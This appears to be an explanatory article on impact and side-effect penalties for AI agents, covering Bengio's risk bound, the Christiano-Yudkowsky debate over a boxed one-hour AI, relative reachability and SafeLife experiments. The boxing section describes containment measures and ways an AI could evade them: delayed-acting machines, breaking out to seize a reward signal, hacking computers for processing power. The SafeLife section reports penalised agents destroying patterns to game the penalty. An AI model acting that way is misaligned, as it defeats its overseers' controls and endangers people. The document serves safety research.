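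The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a separate estimator that accounts for uncertainty by considering many hypotheses about how the world works, weighted by Bayesian probabilities. It puts a cautious upper bound on the probability that an action would cause harm, and the system can reject the action if the bound is too high.

An invented example shows how a bound differs from an average. Suppose the estimator is 95% sure that a chemical is safe. Releasing it has a 0.1% chance of hurting someone if it is safe and a 90% chance if it is toxic. The average risk is about 4.6%, which might pass a 5% limit. But if the estimator bounds the risk by using the worst hypothesis that has at least a 1% probability, the bound is 90%, and the system doesn't release the chemical. This partly answers Arbital's worry about a poison that the predictor doesn't recognize, as long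 as toxicity is among the hypotheses.

Such caution can stop chaotic effects from cancelling. If "the sneeze sends the storm to region 3" counts as a hypothesis, it has a probability of 10%, and in the worst case the storm is certain to hit region 3. The hypotheses therefore have to be about lasting facts, such as whether a chemical is toxic, and leave the weather to chance within each hypothesis. The designer faced the same choice with the patients' traits T. The designer also has to define harm, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

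### One hour and a sealed box

Christiano proposes counting only effects outside the box during the next hour and reading the answer afterwards, which makes the forecasts much less demanding. The box would be well insulated, and a quantum measurement would control a switch that either lets all the AI's actions through or blocks them. The penalty would be the distance between the two resulting distributions. After thirty minutes, the operators would destroy everything in the box except a single register holding the answer.

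In an hour, the box's small disturbances have little time to change the weather. Using a more skilled predictor also makes less difference, because many of the effects that only a very good predictor could foresee, such as the consequences of the answer, come too late to count. The AI might try to get around the time limit by sending out machines that wait until the hour is over to act. Christiano thought this would be hard to do without predictably affecting something outside the box during the hour, provided the operators really erased the box's contents.

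Yudkowsky asked whether all this amounted to an AI that cares only about the next hour, can output only a limited number of bits, and gets blown up afterwards. As far as he could tell, none of the safety in Christiano's example came from the impact measure.

Christiano answered with the example of an AI that has an hour to maximize the probability of a reward signal. It might break out and kill everyone to secure the signal, and the penalty discourages that. He described the measure as a formal version of "stay in the box", and said he had continued the debate only to show that butterfly effects weren't a problem for it. wedrifid pointed out that penalizing effects outside the box would also stop the AI from hacking other computers to get extra processing power.

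So the penalty adds some safety during the hour, when a short planning horizon alone wouldn't prevent an attack. After the hour Yudkowsky is right, because any remaining safety comes from destroying the computer and limiting the size of its answer. Christiano also doubted that anyone could define "the next hour" or "inside the box" for an AI. He was more sceptical than Armstrong that a definition of low impact could leave an AI able to do useful tasks.

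| Source of the forecasts | Do chaotic effects cancel? | Does the score depend on the agent's skill? | Can the agent influence the forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs | Until the agent can predict them | Yes | Yes |
| Ideal predictor | Only if it would be uncertain too | Not on average, for a fixed plan | Only its estimate of them |
| Fixed separate model | Yes, if it isn't overconfident | Only through the search for errors | No, but it can exploit errors |
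| The agent's beliefs, for one hour outside a box | Mostly, since they have little time to grow | Less | Yes |

### Relative reachability in a random world

Early experiments avoided much of this problem because they took place in small simulated worlds, where a program can calculate what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, an early version of the paper on stepwise relative reachability, penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The reachability of a state s from a state v is

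C(v; s) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from v to s, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all the ways it could act. If the agent can never reach s, C is 0. The penalty adds up, over every s, how much less reachable s is from the current state than from the baseline state.

This formula already averages over chance events on the way to s. If γ is 0.9 and the agent's best route has a 50% chance of reaching s in two steps and otherwise never gets there, the reachability is 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41. But the formula starts from two single states, the actual state and a hypothetical baseline. In a random world, many baseline states are possible, and the formula doesn't determine which to use.

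Suppose a person who walks through a room has a 10% chance of breaking a vase, and the agent does nothing. If the baseline comes from a separate random run, there is a 9% chance that the vase is broken in the actual world and intact in the baseline. The agent then gets a penalty for an accident it didn't cause. If both runs use the same random numbers, the vase ends up the same in both and the penalty is 0. Comparing the two forecasts also gives 0, because the chance of a broken vase is 10% in each.

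Now suppose the agent keeps the person out of the room and breaks the vase itself with 10% probability. The forecast for the vase is unchanged, so comparing forecasts still gives a penalty of 0. With shared random numbers, the agent gets a penalty in the 9% of cases where it breaks a vase that would have survived. Shared random numbers therefore distinguish interference from inaction better here, but only a simulator can supply them.

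The experiments by Krakovna and colleagues didn't test this. Their conveyor belt, for example, moves exactly one cell after every action, so there is only one possible baseline. The researchers also calculated the penalties with full knowledge of the environment. The later version defines reachability for worlds with randomness, but its method for learning reachability assumes a deterministic world.

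The researchers expected that an agent still learning about its surroundings would estimate the penalty from what it knew so far. It wouldn't be penalized for cutting off states it didn't know about, so it would still cause side effects during training. Outside a fully known simulation, then, even a penalty that seems to concern the state of the world depends on the agent's knowledge.

### Comparing distributions in SafeLife

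In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built side-effect test levels in which chance and chaos play a large part. They point out that reachability is especially hard to use in random environments because the agent almost never visits the same state twice.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. The agent walks around the grid and adds or removes living cells. It must either build patterns in marked places or remove red ones. Green patterns have no effect on its reward and are often easy to wreck. Some levels also contain spawners, which create living cells at random and produce yellow patterns that never stabilize.

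To measure side effects, the program lets the board keep running after the agent has finished and samples 1,000 successive states. It then runs a copy of the starting board without the agent for as long as the agent played, and samples another 1,000 states from that point. For each set, it calculates how often each kind of cell occupies each place on the grid, which gives one map of average densities with the agent and one without.

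The side-effect score for each kind of cell is the earth mover's distance between its two maps. Moving a cell by k places adds tanh(k/5) to the score, which is 0.20 for one place, 0.76 for five and never more than 1. If one map contains more living cells than the other, each extra cell adds 1. Nudging a pattern therefore adds little, while destroying it adds about as much as moving it to the far side of the board.

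Here, one long run stands in for many possible runs. This works if the board passes through its typical states quickly and in the usual proportions, a property called ergodicity. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that SafeLife is close enough to ergodic when the agent isn't interfering, because patterns either settle or keep regrowing within far fewer than 1,000 steps.

If the agent walks through a yellow pattern, the pattern soon re-forms with different details but similar densities, so the agent's measured effect is close to zero. A fragile green pattern doesn't recover, and the damage shows up in the score. However, the maps don't record how the states of different cells are correlated. Two cells that are alive at alternate times have the same densities as two that are alive together half the time. In this respect the measure is closer to a distance between expected outcomes than to a comparison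 of complete distributions.

Sampling also adds noise. Two sets of 1,000 states from a random board differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, even if the agent has changed nothing. The noise falls with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states.

This measure uses the game's own simulator as its predictor, which is exact and separate from the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley used it only for testing. Training on the same measure would teach agents to pass that test, and they thought a full simulation shouldn't be part of training. They instead trained agents with a cruder penalty that subtracts λ points for every cell that differs from its starting state.

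The table shows how well agents with this crude penalty removed red patterns on levels with spawners. The scores are fractions of each level's maximum, averaged over 100 levels that each agent played ten times.

| Penalty λ | Task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

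Without a penalty, the agent's yellow side effects are no larger than the sampling noise. With λ at 0.5, they rise tenfold. The spawners keep creating cells that weren't there at the start, so the agent destroys the new patterns to return the board to its original state. It also takes 988 steps on average instead of 131. With λ at 1.5, it does almost nothing. None of the four settings reduced the green side effects much without either destroying the yellow patterns or keeping the agent from doing the task.

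On levels without spawners, the same penalty worked better. Raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced green side effects from 0.27 to 0.10, while task completion fell from 0.76 to 0.53. The failure with spawners is the usual problem with a starting-state baseline, and the distributional measure detected it. This experiment used that measure only to grade agents, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained on it would behave well.

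Wainwright and Eckersley suggest that an agent could learn an approximate simulator of its own and use it to estimate side effects. The forecasts would then come from the agent again, and its penalties would depend on how good its simulator was.

Two later projects used SafeLife without having the agent forecast the whole board. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. An earlier version generated these goals at random, but in a game this complex, the agent would have needed an enormous amount of experience to estimate how well it could pursue each one. The SafeLife version used a single extra goal. How well the agent could pursue it is measured as an expected score, which already averages over chance, but one number contains much less information about the world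 than a map of the board.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's information about side effects to train a separate "virtual safety agent", which was meant to work across different tasks and settings. The researchers measured side effects after each episode, on levels not used in training. This separates the safety judgement from the agent doing the task, but the training signal still comes from SafeLife. An AI in the real world would need another source for that signal, because nobody can rerun the world without the AI.
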